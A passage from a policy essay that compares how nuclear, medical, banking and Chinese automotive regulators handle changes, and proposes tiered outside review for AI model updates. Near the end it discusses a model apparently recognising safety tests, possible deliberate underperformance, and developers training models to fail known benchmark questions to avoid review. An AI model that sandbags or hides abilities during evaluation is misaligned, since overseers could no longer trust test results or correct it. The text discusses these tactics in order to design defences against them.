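A maker that tested this update only on the new hospital's patients would have reported a clear success. The experiment used simple fine-tuning on new images alone, and mixing in some of the old ones would probably have limited the damage. Even so, the result is a strong reason to include the original test set in any plan. The FDA's comparison with the original device encourages this.

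The alternative is to give each hospital its own version. The FDA allows a plan to include local changes if the maker explains what conditions would justify them. Ferrario and Hatherley note that this has a drawback for users, because two copies of what appears to be the same system can behave differently. A radiologist who moved between hospitals would have to learn how each version behaves.

### Nuclear plants: eight questions before a change

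A nuclear plant makes many changes to its equipment and procedures, most of which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) doesn't review beforehand. An NRC rule, 10 CFR 50.59, sets out which changes need prior approval. Changes are judged against the plant's safety analysis report, which describes the accidents the designers considered, the equipment that prevents or limits them, and the calculations showing that the results are acceptable.

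The operator first screens a proposed change by asking whether it could adversely affect anything the safety analysis relies on. Repainting an office wouldn't, so the operator can go ahead. A slower valve in the emergency cooling system might, so the operator must write a full evaluation. It needs the NRC's approval, in the form of a licence amendment, if the change would do any of the following:

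1. increase the frequency of an accident in the safety analysis more than minimally;
2. increase the likelihood that equipment important to safety malfunctions more than minimally;
3. increase the consequences of an analysed accident more than minimally;
4. increase the consequences of such a malfunction more than minimally;
5. create the possibility of a different type of accident from any in the analysis;
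6. create the possibility of a malfunction with a different result from any in the analysis;
7. exceed or alter a design limit for one of the barriers that hold in radioactive material;
8. depart from a calculation method that the safety analysis uses.

A change to the plant's technical specifications, the operating limits written into its licence, always needs approval.

Before a revision in 1999, the rule required approval if the probability or consequences of an accident "may be increased" at all. Read literally, that included changes with no practical importance. The revised rule requires approval only if the increase is "more than minimal", and the NRC endorsed guidance on the meaning of that phrase written by the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade body. An increase in radiation dose is minimal if it is no more than a tenth of the gap between the current estimate and the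 legal limit, and the resulting dose stays within the NRC's stricter review guidelines.

If the calculated dose from an accident is 100 units and the limit is 250, the operator may add up to 15 units, a tenth of the 150-unit gap, without asking for approval. The next change may then add a tenth of the remaining 135, or 13.5. After seven such changes, the operator could have used about half of the original margin, but it could never reach the limit this way. Each change is measured against the dose after the previous one, much as an AI developer might compare each model only with the one before, but the permitted increase shrinks as the dose nears the limit.

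The last four criteria require no estimate of size. A change that could cause a new kind of accident goes to the NRC however unlikely that accident is, because nobody has analysed it. The eighth criterion stops an operator from making a change look safe by switching to a more favourable calculation. An AI developer that replaced a hard biology test with an easier one just before a release would be making a similar switch.

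### When an operator screens a change wrongly

The operator must keep its written evaluations and send the NRC a summary at least every two years. NRC inspectors examine a sample of changes, including ones that the operator screened out at the first step. They treat violations as formal enforcement matters, because an operator that wrongly skips the application denies the NRC the chance to review the change.

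Software has been a recurring problem. In 2010, the NRC sent operators a notice about the LaSalle plant in Illinois, where inspectors had found fault with the company's evaluation of a new digital system for moving control rods. A computer that replaces a relay can have the same specified function but fail in ways the old analysis didn't cover.

The best-known dispute concerns the San Onofre plant in California. Its operator, Southern California Edison, replaced the plant's steam generators in 2010 and 2011 after deciding that the new design didn't need prior approval as a whole. In January 2012 a tube in one of the new generators leaked, and inspectors found unexpected wear in many other tubes. The company retired both reactors in 2013 without restarting them. The NRC's inspector general reported in 2014 that a 2009 inspection had missed an opportunity to find weaknesses in the company's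 evaluation.

A licence review might not have saved the plant. The tubes wore out because they vibrated, and the manufacturer's computer model had underestimated the steam speeds that caused the vibration. Reviewers who accepted that model would have made the same mistake. The case does show that checking a sample of decisions afterwards can miss a very large one.

In an emergency, operators may depart from their licence if they must act at once to protect the public and see no permitted alternative. A senior licensed operator has to approve the action. The exception covers actions during a crisis, so operators can't use it to keep a convenient change in place indefinitely. For less immediate problems, the NRC can issue a licence amendment on a shortened timetable.

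These criteria may not last in their present form. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to overhaul its regulations within 18 months.

### Banks: measuring how much a change saves the company

Large EU banks may use their own models to estimate how risky their loans are. These estimates determine each bank's risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier loans count for more. The bank must hold capital in proportion to that total, so a model that makes its loans look safer saves it money.

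Commission Delegated Regulation 529/2014 sorts changes to these models into three groups. The most important changes need the supervisor's permission. For a middle group, the bank must notify the supervisor at least two months before the change takes effect. The bank reports the rest afterwards, at least once a year. For credit risk, the regulation classifies some changes by type. A new definition of when a borrower has defaulted, for example, needs permission whatever its effect. For all other changes, the regulation sets thresholds based on how far the change would reduce risk-weighted assets.

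Take an invented bank with €200 billion in risk-weighted assets for credit risk, of which its mortgage model accounts for €10 billion.

| Fall caused by the change | Share of the model's total | Share of the bank's total | What the bank must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| €0.2 billion | 2% | 0.1% | Report it afterwards |
| €0.6 billion | 6% | 0.3% | Give two months' notice |
| €1.6 billion | 16% | 0.8% | Obtain permission |

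A fall of 5% in the model's total requires advance notice, and a fall of 15% requires permission. A fall of 1.5% in the whole bank's total also requires permission, which matters for the biggest models. If the mortgage model accounted for €100 billion, a fall of only 3% in its total would require permission.

These credit-risk thresholds count only decreases. A change that makes the bank hold more capital is less suspicious, because the bank has no financial reason to exaggerate its risk. The greater concern is that a new model may understate risk. In January 2012, for example, the American bank JPMorgan Chase adopted a model that halved the reported risk of one trading portfolio, which went on to lose more than $6 billion that year.

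To keep banks from avoiding review, the regulation also forbids them to split one material change into several smaller ones and requires them to choose the stricter group when they are unsure where a change belongs. US state AI laws contain neither rule, even though they let developers define for themselves what counts as a substantial modification.

The bank classifies each change and documents its purpose, its measured effect, the result of an independent validation and the version numbers. Supervisors can challenge the classification when they receive the notice. EU law also requires them to review each bank's use of internal models at least every three years, which gives them another chance to find misclassified changes.

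Between 2016 and 2021, the European Central Bank carried out 200 investigations of models at 65 banks, and its decisions added about €275 billion to the banks' risk-weighted assets. Most of the increase came from faults in the models or stricter readings of the rules, so it is weak evidence of how often banks misclassify changes. But it shows that a bank's own figure for the effect of a change can be wrong, since the bank calculates that figure with the model in question.

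The banking regulation has no fast route for urgent corrections. A fast route is less necessary in banking than in medicine or nuclear power, because a bank that discovers its model is too optimistic can hold extra capital at once and apply to correct the model later. The only comparable stopgaps for an AI model that has begun to help people make weapons are withdrawing it and restricting its use.

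The rules are also under revision. The EU's 2024 reform of bank capital law required the European Banking Authority to redraft the test for which changes to credit-risk models count as material.

### China's limits on updates to driver assistance

Carmakers can change how a car steers and brakes by sending it new software. Since 2022, China has required carmakers to file these updates with its industry ministry. They must provide evidence that the car still complies if an update affects technical features covered by its original approval, and they need the ministry's consent if it affects automated driving.

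In February 2025, the ministry and the country's market regulator issued a joint notice tightening these controls. On 29 March, a Xiaomi SU7 that had been using driver assistance crashed on a motorway in Anhui province, killing three people. The ministry called in nearly 60 car industry representatives on 16 April. According to Reuters, the ministry told them to stop testing and improving driver-assistance software on customers' cars without approval. Chinese press reports say it also asked them to update less often and manage their versions more carefully.

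The carmaker classifies the update first, and the ministry can check the filing against the car's approved specifications. An update that repairs a safety defect counts as a recall, so the company must also report it to the market regulator. This keeps carmakers from repairing dangerous faults without a public record, but it also adds paperwork when speed matters most.

A limit on update frequency is easy to check because anyone with a car can count the updates. But it delays good updates as much as bad ones, and it encourages companies to put more into each update, which the surveys of software teams suggest is riskier. The limit is easier to defend for driver assistance than for most software, because a driver who has learned when the car brakes may be in danger if that changes overnight.

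### General-purpose models have no fixed list of harms

These methods all depend on knowing in advance what counts as harm. The monitor's maker can count missed patients and false alarms, a nuclear operator can calculate a radiation dose, and a bank can calculate a change in required capital. These measures are imperfect, but they stay the same from one version to the next, so a regulator can define "minimal" or "material" with a number.

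Nuclear power has radiation limits, but AI developers have no comparable measure for catastrophic misuse. A rise from 60% to 70% on a virology test doesn't correspond to a known increase in the chance of an attack. A threshold on such a test can still be a useful warning, but reviewers can't rely on it as much as on a radiation limit.

The permitted uses are narrow too. Every change in an FDA plan must keep the device within its intended use, so the agency can tell that a monitor predicting future instability has gone too far. A general-purpose model has no intended use in this sense. Buyers of the same system may use it to write poems, search for software flaws or plan experiments, and each new version may do something that its developer neither planned nor tested. Under the FDA's approach, a large share of model updates would have to go back for review because of such abilities.

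Medical regulators haven't solved this problem either. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) reported in June that the FDA had authorised about 1,450 AI devices, but apparently none that used generative AI, which produces text or images. The closest was RecovryAI's patient-facing application, which in March received a designation that speeds up review. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that the FDA's system works because most authorised devices use fixed algorithms whose logic experts can examine, and that nobody knows whether it will work for devices whose outputs are hard to validate. The evidence for change plans therefore comes almost entirely from software that is narrower than the models in ChatGPT or Claude.

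Some people think the device framework is the wrong one. The Congressional Research Service describes a proposal to regulate generative AI in medicine more like a health care provider than a product. Hospitals rely on qualifications, supervision and the power to suspend a doctor, rather than asking for a new licence each time the doctor learns something. That approach suits a system with open-ended uses better, but it assumes that a competent doctor won't change abruptly, and a retrained model may.

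Change plans assume that the test is independent of the thing being tested, but developers increasingly use one language model to judge another's answers and keep whichever version the judge rates higher. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) warns that judges from different model families can share the same errors. In its 2026 discussion paper on generative AI devices, the FDA suggests that makers might re-run benchmarks after a modification and asks how to evaluate an AI supervisor, but it doesn't specify what evidence should support an update that an AI judge selected. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* proposes that doctors or other clinical evaluators independently check such updates under the terms of the change plan. It notes that much of its evidence comes from preprints and that the proposal needs testing.

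The nuclear rule depends on a list of accidents that someone has already analysed. Four of its eight criteria concern the kind of change instead of its size, which makes the rule look more transferable, but a reviewer can identify "a different type of accident" only by comparing it with that list. Engineers have built up the list for reactors over decades, and the physics behind it doesn't change. The nearest equivalent for an AI model is the developer's own argument that its risks are acceptable, such as the one in an EU Model Report. If the developer names the ways the model could cause harm and the safeguards against each, a reviewer can check whether an update adds a new way to cause harm or weakens a safeguard. If the developer reports only that it tested the model and found it safe enough, the reviewer can't tell.

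AI models also change faster than medical devices or nuclear equipment. The medical devices that Wu and colleagues studied went a median of 17 months between updates, and San Onofre's owners expected their new steam generators to last for decades. Inspectors who arrive a year or two after a change can still find the same equipment in service. An AI model may be several versions out of date by then, so a regulator that relied on inspecting changes after release would have to do so much sooner.

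In all three Western systems, the company classifies its own changes, as AI developers do now, but it uses a definition that a regulator wrote or approved. The company must record its reasons, and an official with legal powers can read them and overrule the classification. The bank rule also puts doubtful cases in the stricter group. These features are the strongest part of the comparison, and none of them requires a reliable scale of catastrophic risk.

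## Deciding which changes need outside sign-off

Written definitions and official oversight do not settle which AI model changes should need outside approval. In principle, a review is worthwhile if the harm it is likely to prevent outweighs its cost and the delay it causes. Developers and regulators rarely know these amounts, so they need rules based on things they can observe.

AI developers already compare new models with old ones before deciding how much to test, and regulators in banking, medicine and nuclear power already sort changes into grades. Rotating the tests and giving government the power to block a model are still proposals. The cost test, four tiers, audits, emergency path and dispute rules described below combine practices and proposals like these in a way that none of the main AI laws or company frameworks does.

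### A cost test for one change

An outside review is worth its cost when:

p × L × Δd > C + T × D

On the left, p is the chance that the change contains a severe flaw, L is the loss the flaw would cause, and Δd is how much outside review raises the chance of catching the flaw and stopping the change. On the right, C is the cost of the review, T is the delay in days, and D is the cost of each day's delay. The comparison resembles a negligence test that the American judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, which weighs the burden of a precaution against the probability and size of the harm.

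In a hypothetical case, an update has a 1 in 500 chance of a severe flaw that would cause $5 billion of harm, and outside review raises the chance of stopping it by 30 percentage points. The review prevents an expected loss of 1/500 × $5 billion × 0.3, or $3 million. It costs $500,000 plus 20 days of delay at $100,000 a day, or $2.5 million in total, so it is worth waiting for.

If the chance of the same flaw is 1 in 50,000, the review costs $2.5 million and prevents an expected loss of $30,000. The review is worth its cost only if the chance is higher than about 1 in 600.

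The test also gives a reason to make reviews binding. Suppose outsiders find 40% of the severe flaws that the company missed, and the company acts on three-quarters of their warnings, so Δd is 0.3. If the company acted on only half, Δd would be 0.2 and the benefit would be $2 million, less than the review costs. If the outsiders could stop the change themselves, Δd would be 0.4 and the benefit would be $4 million.

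T includes any time the change spends in a queue. If overloaded reviewers took 100 days, the cost would rise to $10.5 million and review would no longer be worthwhile, although the update would be just as dangerous. If they took five days, the cost would fall to $1 million, and review would be worthwhile for any change with more than about a 1 in 1,500 chance of the flaw. Faster reviewers should therefore look at more changes.

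### Why the test fails for the most dangerous changes

The hardest number to estimate is p. In April 2025, the Frontier Model Forum said there was no consensus on how to turn even the most realistic tests into estimates of real-world risk. Researchers have begun to explore one method that combines the help a model gives an attacker with the number of potential attackers, how likely they are to try, and how likely they are to succeed.

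Suppose 200 people could attempt a certain attack, 1% of them try, and the update raises each attacker's chance of success by 0.1 percentage points. Then p is 200 × 0.01 × 0.001, or 0.002, as in the first example. If each of the three estimates is five times too high, the true value is 0.000016 and the review isn't worth doing. Errors that large wouldn't be surprising, since nobody has a count of people who would attack if they could.

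A good safety record doesn't help much either. After n changes without a severe flaw, p could still plausibly be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Showing that p was below 1 in 600 would take about 1,800 consecutive safe changes, or almost 35 years at one a week, and the early results would be weak evidence about the later models.

A catastrophic L causes a different problem, because the test would then require review of almost every change. If the loss were $5 trillion, review would be worthwhile whenever p exceeded about 1 in 600,000, and nobody can show that the risk from an update to a highly capable model is lower than that.

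A company doing its own calculation would get a very different answer, because it can't lose more than it is worth. If it counted only the $1 million maximum fine under California's SB 53, it would value the review in the first example at $600. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Dario Amodei wants AI regulation to leave companies open to civil lawsuits, which would make them count more of the harm they cause.

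Some politicians reject this kind of comparison for the most powerful systems. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that US Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, whatever a review found.

The formula also treats p as a fixed property of the change. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, objects to thinking of AI development as a roll of dice with set odds of disaster, because the odds depend on what developers do. A developer that expects outside review may take more care, which could prevent flaws before the review begins. Review could also have the opposite effect if the company's own testers left the hard work to the outsiders.

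Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, thought a mature understanding of AI risk could easily take decades. He recommended that companies adopt rough commitments early and keep revising them, and that critics watch how often companies revise them and whether companies resolve the questions they have listed as open. The tiers below are similarly rough, and some of the boundaries would probably prove wrong in the first year of use.

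### Four tiers of change

The tiers replace p and L with questions that a developer can answer and an outsider can check.

| Tier | Changes it covers | When the developer may proceed |
|---|---|---|
| Log only | Changes that cannot plausibly affect a sensitive domain | At once, after recording the change |
| Internal review | Changes that might affect one, but leave dangerous ability and behaviour within the normal variation between tests | When the company's own assessment team agrees |
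| Notice with later audit | Small measured changes that leave the model far from any capability threshold, and repairs that only tighten a safeguard | Five business days after sending reviewers the evidence, unless they call the change in for sign-off |
| Outside sign-off | Changes that create a new way to cause harm, weaken a safeguard, or bring the model near a capability threshold | When the outside reviewers approve |

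The developer first checks whether a change belongs in the strictest tier. It does if it adds a tool, an ability or a group of users that the last approved safety argument didn't cover, or if it weakens a safeguard that argument relied on. Such a change needs sign-off even if the model's test scores stay the same, just as a change to a US nuclear plant that could cause a new kind of accident goes to the regulator, however unlikely the accident is.

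If the answer is no, but the change might still affect a sensitive domain, the developer tests the new version against the last version that outside reviewers approved. The tier depends on how much the two versions differ and how close the new one is to a threshold. Doubtful cases go to the stricter tier, as under the EU's banking rule.

Leading AI companies already vary outside review in a similar way. In its report on third-party assessments, the Frontier Model Forum suggests that a targeted check of the developer's work may be enough for a model far from a threshold, but that a model near or above the threshold might also benefit from independent tests. Reviewers could use the same principle to decide how much work each sign-off needs.

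The test of dangerous ability doesn't cover every harm. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, proposes that US government agencies that use AI to make decisions be required to go through a new legal process when an update amounts to changing the rule the system applies. For example, if a benefits agency's new model began refusing claims that the old one accepted, the agency would have changed its policy without any official deciding to, and a virology test would not detect the change.

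Caputo also warns that procedures pile up. One revision of a US air-quality standard took three years, drew 700,000 public comments and included a 200-page preamble, all to change a single number. A regulator could limit this buildup by giving each entry in the sign-off tier an expiry date and renewing it only if recent reviews had found problems.

### Comparing the new version with the old one

The screen in the middle of this procedure is an established practice that developers call a relative capability assessment. According to the Frontier Model Forum, a new model can pass if it is broadly less capable than a model the developer already considers safe without safeguards. It can also pass if it is about as capable as a model that specific safeguards have made safe, provided the new model will have similar safeguards.

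The tester runs both models on the same tests, with the same prompting methods, and repeats the runs because answers vary. The tests need to be hard enough that neither model has mastered them, or they can't show a difference. The tester also has to check that a model with a low score couldn't do the tasks, rather than refused to. Developers may begin with part of a test and run the rest only if the first scores are close to a level of concern. Most of this is automatic, so the comparison takes days.

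Developers can take some measurements during training, before a model can follow instructions well enough to take a test. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next fragment of a text, so a fall in perplexity on virology papers suggests that the model is learning virology. Some developers also skip the full assessment for models trained with less than a set amount of computing, unless the model is specialised, such as one trained mainly on biological sequences.

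If a screen of this kind cleared 42 of a developer's 52 weekly updates, a single team that can review 13 a year could handle the other ten.

The screen has serious blind spots, though. The chemical-ordering tool would pass easily, because version 5's scores would be the same with or without it. The Frontier Model Forum wants experts to judge qualitatively new abilities, such as operating a computer, separately from the benchmarks. It also notes that testing models one at a time can miss what two of them could do together, when one is good at ideas and the other at carrying them out. (The Forum makes this point about a different kind of test, but it applies equally here.)

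Results also go out of date. After a release, users find better prompts and tools, so a model can become more capable in practice without any change to its weights. An approval should therefore lapse after a set period, perhaps six months, even if the developer has changed nothing.

Small gains are particularly hard to interpret near a threshold, and the tests are becoming less informative. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

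The last blind spot is deliberate underperformance by the model. In April 2025, the Frontier Model Forum did not yet consider this a significant risk. Since then, GPT-6 Astra has recognised about half of its safety tests as tests. A model would need this ability to underperform only when tested, though this doesn't show that Astra did so. An unexpectedly low score should therefore trigger external review, just as an unexpectedly high one would. The Forum already suggests more testing in such cases, because a low score can also mean that the test is broken.

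### Six changes to version 5

In the running example, reviewers have approved version 5 for customers. They have not approved it for the teams building version 6, because it was much better than expected at writing training code. The developer now plans six more changes.

| Change | Tier | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Edit the system prompt to make answers shorter | Log only | It adds no ability and touches no safeguard |
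| Offer a cheaper copy with less precisely stored weights | Internal review | The copy should be no more capable, and the screen can confirm this |
| Patch the biology classifier to block more dangerous requests | Notice with later audit, without the five-day wait | It tightens a safeguard, and waiting would leave the gap open |
| Train the model further on programming tasks | Outside sign-off | Programming skill carries over to cyber operations and AI research, and version 5 may be near a threshold |
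| Connect a tool that orders chemicals | Outside sign-off | It creates a new way to cause harm |
| Build a new base model | Outside sign-off before training, internal use and release | No approved version is similar enough for the screen to be reliable |

Small differences in a change can move it to another tier. A system-prompt edit that told the model to believe anyone who claimed to be a biologist would need sign-off because it would weaken a safeguard. A classifier patch that let more requests through would also need sign-off, even if the developer only wanted to stop blocking legitimate customers. The cheaper copy would need sign-off if tests showed that it refused fewer dangerous requests than the original.

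The programming run is the most debatable case. A company whose model was far behind the leaders could reasonably use the notice tier, and a ban on all unreviewed programming updates would stop some products from working as they do now. For a model close to a threshold, the screen isn't precise enough to justify an exemption, so reviewers would see the training plan first and then test the finished checkpoint.

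### Who decides which tier applies

The developer has to make the first classification, because nobody else knows about every change. It should use a regulator's definition, and outside reviewers should be able to move the change to a stricter tier. A short description and the screening results would be enough for most of these decisions. Embedded evaluators, who already have access to the company's systems, could check that the description was accurate.

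The team that built a change shouldn't also classify it. The Frontier Model Forum reports that most leading developers keep assessment teams separate from development teams. Some also separate the assessors from the executives who make the final decision and take formal responsibility for the remaining risk.

Even so, a company's classification becomes hard to trust near a threshold. Anthropic's policy on AI research sets a threshold at a doubling of the pace of progress. In August 2026, the company said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company was less certain in the private version of its report. Its central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR,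 which read the private version, calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a figure of 1.97.

METR's later study prompted another disagreement. After reading it alongside Anthropic's policy, METR's Ajeya Cotra said the company appeared to have already crossed the threshold, as quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

The choice of data also affected the result. Infobae reports that Anthropic's system card for a model called Haiku 5.5 gave an acceleration of 1.7, and that METR's figure was higher because it included unreleased models. In informal polls, staff estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, but METR considered this very weak evidence.

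A regulator's definition would have to specify the measure and the models it covers before anyone sees the results. It should also count a threshold as crossed when the margin of error includes it. METR's estimate of 1.9 had a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so it would have counted as crossing any threshold up to 2.8.

### Keeping developers from gaming the tests

Companies usually train models to score higher on benchmarks, but this procedure would give them a reason to lower some scores, because a model that looked weak at virology would avoid outside review. A developer could train its model to fail or refuse the known questions while leaving the underlying ability intact.

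Rotating the tests or keeping some private, as Abraham and Bucknall suggest, would make this harder but wouldn't rule it out. Reviewers could also compare public and private results. Suppose version 5 scored 60% on both a public and a private virology test, and an update scores 48% on the public test and 61% on the private one. The update probably hasn't reduced the model's virology ability, so the reviewers should send the update for sign-off and find out why the public score fell.

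The developer can't adjust the model to suit the reviewers' questions if the checkpoint is fixed before the questions are chosen. To fix it, the developer sends reviewers a code calculated from the checkpoint's weights. The reviewers then draw questions at random from a large private collection. They can also fine-tune a copy of the model on a few examples of the dangerous task. If the ability returns almost at once, it was hidden rather than missing.

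Developers can also game the scoring by choosing a favourable method after seeing the results. To prevent this, some preregister their tests, writing down the questions, scoring rules and statistical analysis in advance. The Frontier Model Forum cautions that strict preregistration can be a mistake, because testers often discover faults in a new test only while running it. Letting testers make changes, but requiring them to report results under both the old and new rules, would preserve most of the benefit.

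### Reducing the load on reviewers

Reviewers could approve a plan in advance for changes that a developer makes repeatedly, as the FDA does for medical devices. A plan might allow weekly retraining of the biology classifier, provided that each version misses no more than 4% of the dangerous requests in a private test. Cursor's checkpoints, which come every five hours, would need a similar plan. Such plans fail when a change has an effect that the agreed tests don't measure, which is much more likely with a general-purpose model than with a heart monitor.

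Random audits can cover the changes that are exempt from outside review. Suppose auditors examine a random 5% of these changes and always recognise one that the developer put in the wrong tier. A developer that misclassifies one change a year has a 5% chance of being caught, and one that misclassifies ten has a 40% chance. If auditors examined 20% of the changes, a developer that misclassified ten would have an 89% chance of being caught.

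The penalty also has to be large enough to deter cheating. In the first example, skipping the review saves $2.5 million, so with a 5% chance of discovery, the penalty would have to exceed $50 million. A $1 million fine would have an expected cost of only $50,000. Auditors also need a complete log of changes and a stored copy of each version. Most importantly, an audit happens after the change is in use, so it suits changes whose harm would be small or reversible.

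If embedded evaluators cut the delay from 20 days to five, they would save $1.5 million per review in the first example. Someone the company can't dismiss should still make the final decision.

Staged release lets some people use a new version while testing continues. The Frontier Model Forum lists several forms, including early access for trusted partners, experiments with a limited number of users, and low limits on each person's usage. Suppose the first stage produces 1 million conversations. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 conversations would appear about 100 times, and the developer could withdraw the version. A fault that occurs once in 100 million would have only about a 1% chance of appearing, but it would occur about ten times a month after full release if people then had a billion conversations a month.

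The Frontier Model Forum considers reversible release useful mainly for risks that grow gradually, and much less useful for sudden, severe harm. It doesn't help if the developer publishes the weights, because nobody can recall the copies. It can also fail when the model is used only inside the company, since a model that acts on its own may do something dangerous even with few users.

Training more reviewers would be slow. A government could add them faster by lowering the standard for reviewers, but the reviews might then not be worth their cost. In the first example, if less experienced reviewers cut the delay to ten days but also reduced Δd from 0.3 to 0.1, the review would cost $1.5 million and prevent an expected loss of $1 million.

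Existing reviewers can also save time by reusing earlier work. Caputo expects agencies to do so, because one evaluation of an AI system can support many of the decisions the system makes. A reviewer who had tested the safeguards on a chemical-ordering tool might not have to retest them for the next model, but would still need to test the safeguards and the new model together.

### An emergency path for safety fixes

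The cost test has a different result when a dangerous version is already in use. If a fault causes $1 million of harm a day, waiting 20 days for approval of a fix costs $20 million. With the figures from the first example, reviewing the fix before release would prevent an expected loss of $3 million. The developer should therefore release the fix first and have it reviewed afterwards.

An emergency path could work as follows:

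1. The developer switches off the faulty feature or restores an approved version that doesn't have the fault. It needs no permission for either.
2. If neither is practical, it releases a fix after brief internal tests and tells the reviewers the same day. The fix may tighten a safeguard but may not add an ability.
3. The reviewers examine the fix before anything else in their queue. If they reject it or can't confirm it within 14 days, the developer must return to the first step.

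The classifier patch for version 5 would follow this path. If the developer discovered on Monday that users could get dangerous answers by splitting their questions, it could release the patch that evening, and the reviewers would start reviewing it the next day.

A rollback, which restores an old version, is the safest option only if the old version is better. The previous classifier might have the same unnoticed gap, or the older software might lack a later security patch. The developer also has to restore the matching system prompt, tools and classifiers, because nobody has approved the old weights for use with the new software.

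A hurried fix can also cause harm. A classifier that blocked every question about pathogens would stop misuse but cut off hospital laboratories. The 14-day limit keeps such a fix from becoming permanent by default. Developers may also try to label ordinary updates as emergencies. Auditors should therefore examine every use of the emergency path instead of a sample, and the regulator should publish how often each company uses it.

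### When reviewers disagree or run out of time

If several outside organisations review a change, the rules must specify how many objections can stop it. Suppose three reviewers each catch 60% of dangerous changes and wrongly object to 10% of safe ones, and their mistakes are independent. If one objection is enough, they stop 94% of the dangerous changes and 27% of the safe ones; if two are needed, they stop 65% and 3%. But reviewers who use similar tests will make similar mistakes, so a third opinion adds less than it does in this example.

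A reasonable compromise is to let one objection pause the change but not reject it. The reviewers would then have five business days to repeat the disputed test together on the same checkpoint. This may resolve many disputes, because assessors design their tests differently and, as the Frontier Model Forum notes, the lack of technical standards makes their results hard to compare.

If the reviewers agree on what the model can do but not on whether the risk is acceptable, more testing won't settle the disagreement. A public official should then decide and publish the reasons along with the dissenting opinion. The official would need the legal power to block a model. Amodei's proposal includes that power but, according to Diario TI, doesn't suggest specific capability thresholds.

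Part of the evidence will often have to stay secret. In its study of Anthropic, METR had the right to say whether the company had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on redacted information. An official's published decision should state at least these two things.

It is harder to set a fair rule for when reviewers miss a deadline. If their silence counted as approval, a developer could benefit from sending evidence late or flooding them with submissions, but if it counted as refusal, an understaffed agency could hold up a model indefinitely without giving a reason. Today silence in effect counts as approval, which is why OpenAI could release GPT-6 Astra after SecureBio's shortened review.

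Stopping the clock whenever reviewers are waiting for access or documents would remove the developer's reason to delay providing them. If the reviewers still ran out of time, the change would stay on hold, and they could ask for one extension by naming the unfinished tests. The cost test can also be used to decide whether to grant the extension. In the first example, p × L is $10 million and ten more days of delay cost $1 million, so the extension is worthwhile if it raises the chance of catching a severe flaw by more than 10 percentage points.

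After the extension, the official would have to approve the change, refuse it or allow a limited release, and list any unfinished tests. An unfinished biology test would be a good reason to refuse a new base model that might help people make weapons. The official could allow a limited release of a programming update to a model well below every threshold while the reviewers finished.
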